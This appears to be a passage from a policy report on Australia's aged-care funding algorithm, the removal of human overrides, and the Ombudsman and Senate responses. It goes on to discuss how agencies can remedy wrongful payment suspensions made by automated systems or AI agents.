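Australia's Support at Home program pays for care that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, under rules written into law. The health department objects to calling the algorithm "AI" and describes it as a classification algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*.

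During trials of the Integrated Assessment Tool, assessors could override its result. From 1 November 2025, they were allowed to do so only for short-term care and moves into residential care, according to emails and guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They were not to use an override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

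The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for* that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what role the official who formally makes the decision plays. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that this person decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers accurately describe the applicant. Anything an assessor writes in the free-text boxes goes into the applicant's support plan but does not affect the funding level. Under the EU's test, an assessor with no authority to change the result would not count as meaningfully involved in it.

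People could ask for a review, but reviewers had no more power over the algorithm than assessors did. A reviewer who disagreed with a funding level could only order a reassessment, which meant running the algorithm again. By the time of the hearing, the department had received around 800 requests for review of assessment decisions, finalised 181 and changed the outcome in 24 of those (13%). Some of the unchanged results may also have been wrong, because a reviewer could agree that a level was too low and still be unable to raise it.

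The government had a serious argument for removing the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the senators that under the old system, support for people with similar needs varied widely with where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors had approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level nationally, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He said some people received more than they needed, and the old program had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds. If every assessor could overrule the algorithm, the same differences might return. The department also says that assessors still exercise clinical judgement when they fill in the tool, and that the quality of its results depends on the information they enter.

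The regional gap is hard to explain by need alone, so the case for a common standard is strong, but such a standard can still allow exceptions. The department could have let assessors override it if they gave written reasons, and checked whether some did so far more often than others.

The evidence for removing people from the decision was also weak. The department cites data from more than 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed that data and mainly considered whether it was good enough for building a system that would operate alongside funding assessments. It advised running such a system for a time before letting it affect anyone's funding, and said that judging whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its brief. The department later used more than 200,000 further assessments to adjust the algorithm, which partly addresses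 this concern but does not show that an override was unnecessary.

Criticism of the tool grew during 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed the tool's flaws among the problems that were speeding up older people's decline, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating by April. The department began letting assessors amend completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts called this change a workaround. It helps when someone has entered a wrong answer, but when the answers are right and the level is still wrong, it gives a sympathetic assessor a reason to replace true answers with false ones.

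At the start of July the government promised legislation to allow human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect", which SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) called a concession. The System Governor, who heads the department, would have the final say, according to Ageing Australia, which represents care providers. The group had given the government more than 150 examples of people struggling with the system. The Medical Republic reported that Kate Chaney called the fix "damage control" because it covers only clear errors and only aged care.

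The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result. The investigation did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right, so nobody outside the department can say how often the tool is wrong.

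The Ombudsman wanted the deciding officials to be able to replace any result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The "clearly incorrect" test is much narrower and could exclude someone who needs level 5 but gets level 4. The department only noted the recommendation. In November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The government expects its narrower route to open in January 2027, 14 months after the override ended. It expects an independent review of the algorithm to report in the first half of that year.

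Having the system decide a case again would be an even worse remedy with an AI agent than with a fixed algorithm. A fixed algorithm gives the same level for the same answers, so everyone knows that a second run is pointless. An agent might restore the recipient's payment on the second run by chance, without anyone having found the error, and suspend it again the following month.

### What a corrected decision leaves behind

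When a reviewer sets aside the suspension at step 6, the agency owes the recipient the A$800 it withheld. If it pays a month late and she has borrowed A$800 from a payday lender to cover her rent, the loan may have cost her A$192, because Australian law lets such lenders charge up to 20% upfront and 4% a month. Paying the arrears would not cover that cost. Canada's advice on recoverability helps an agency restore its own systems, but much of the harm occurs outside them.

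Shared data is also hard to recall. If the agency sent the recipient's file to a debt collector at step 8, cancelling the debt does not remove the file from the collector's records. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An Australian agency that corrects data must take reasonable steps to do the same if the person asks. Both duties depend on the agency knowing where the data went, so the log needs an entry for effects. The agency should also search the agent's memory, because a stored note that the recipient "does not respond to letters" could lead to another suspension even after an officer has apologised for the first.

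Compensation differs more between countries than the right to arrears does. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach. The CJEU has held that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the person must prove that she suffered it. In Australia, federal agencies have a scheme for losses caused by defective administration. The scheme is discretionary and the agency that made the mistake decides the claim, so the recipient can ask for her A$192 but cannot insist on it. She would need to show that the suspension caused the loan. She could use the agency's log to establish the date and the amount, and her bank statement to establish the rest.

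An agency that corrects only the cases people complain about will miss most of the others. A jobseeker whose payment was unlawfully cancelled under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, for example, could hardly have known that the software was out of date. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*. It had also commissioned a legal review of whether decisions followed the legislation, and a review of the IT system. Robodebt's refunds likewise came in bulk, after years of individual appeals that had changed little.

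With a fixed program, finding everyone affected by a mistake is fairly simple, because the same code treated them all the same way. An agent may have made the mistake in some files and avoided it in others that look identical, so the agency has to search the records of what the agent did. In the recipient's case, the agency could look for every suspension that followed a letter to an address older than the newest one on file. That search could take minutes if the agency had logged the data the agent read. Otherwise, someone would have to compare the letters with the files by hand.

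The agency should then reopen those cases without waiting for applications. Australian social security law lets the Secretary review a decision on the department's own initiative. Britain's benefits department can also correct its own errors, but under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, if a court rules in a test case that the department has misread the law, other claimants generally can't benefit from the ruling for any earlier period. Sending a letter to the wrong address is a mistake of fact, so the section would not stop the department from paying everyone whose letter was misaddressed. But if the agent had misread the statute, thousands of people might get nothing for the months before the ruling.
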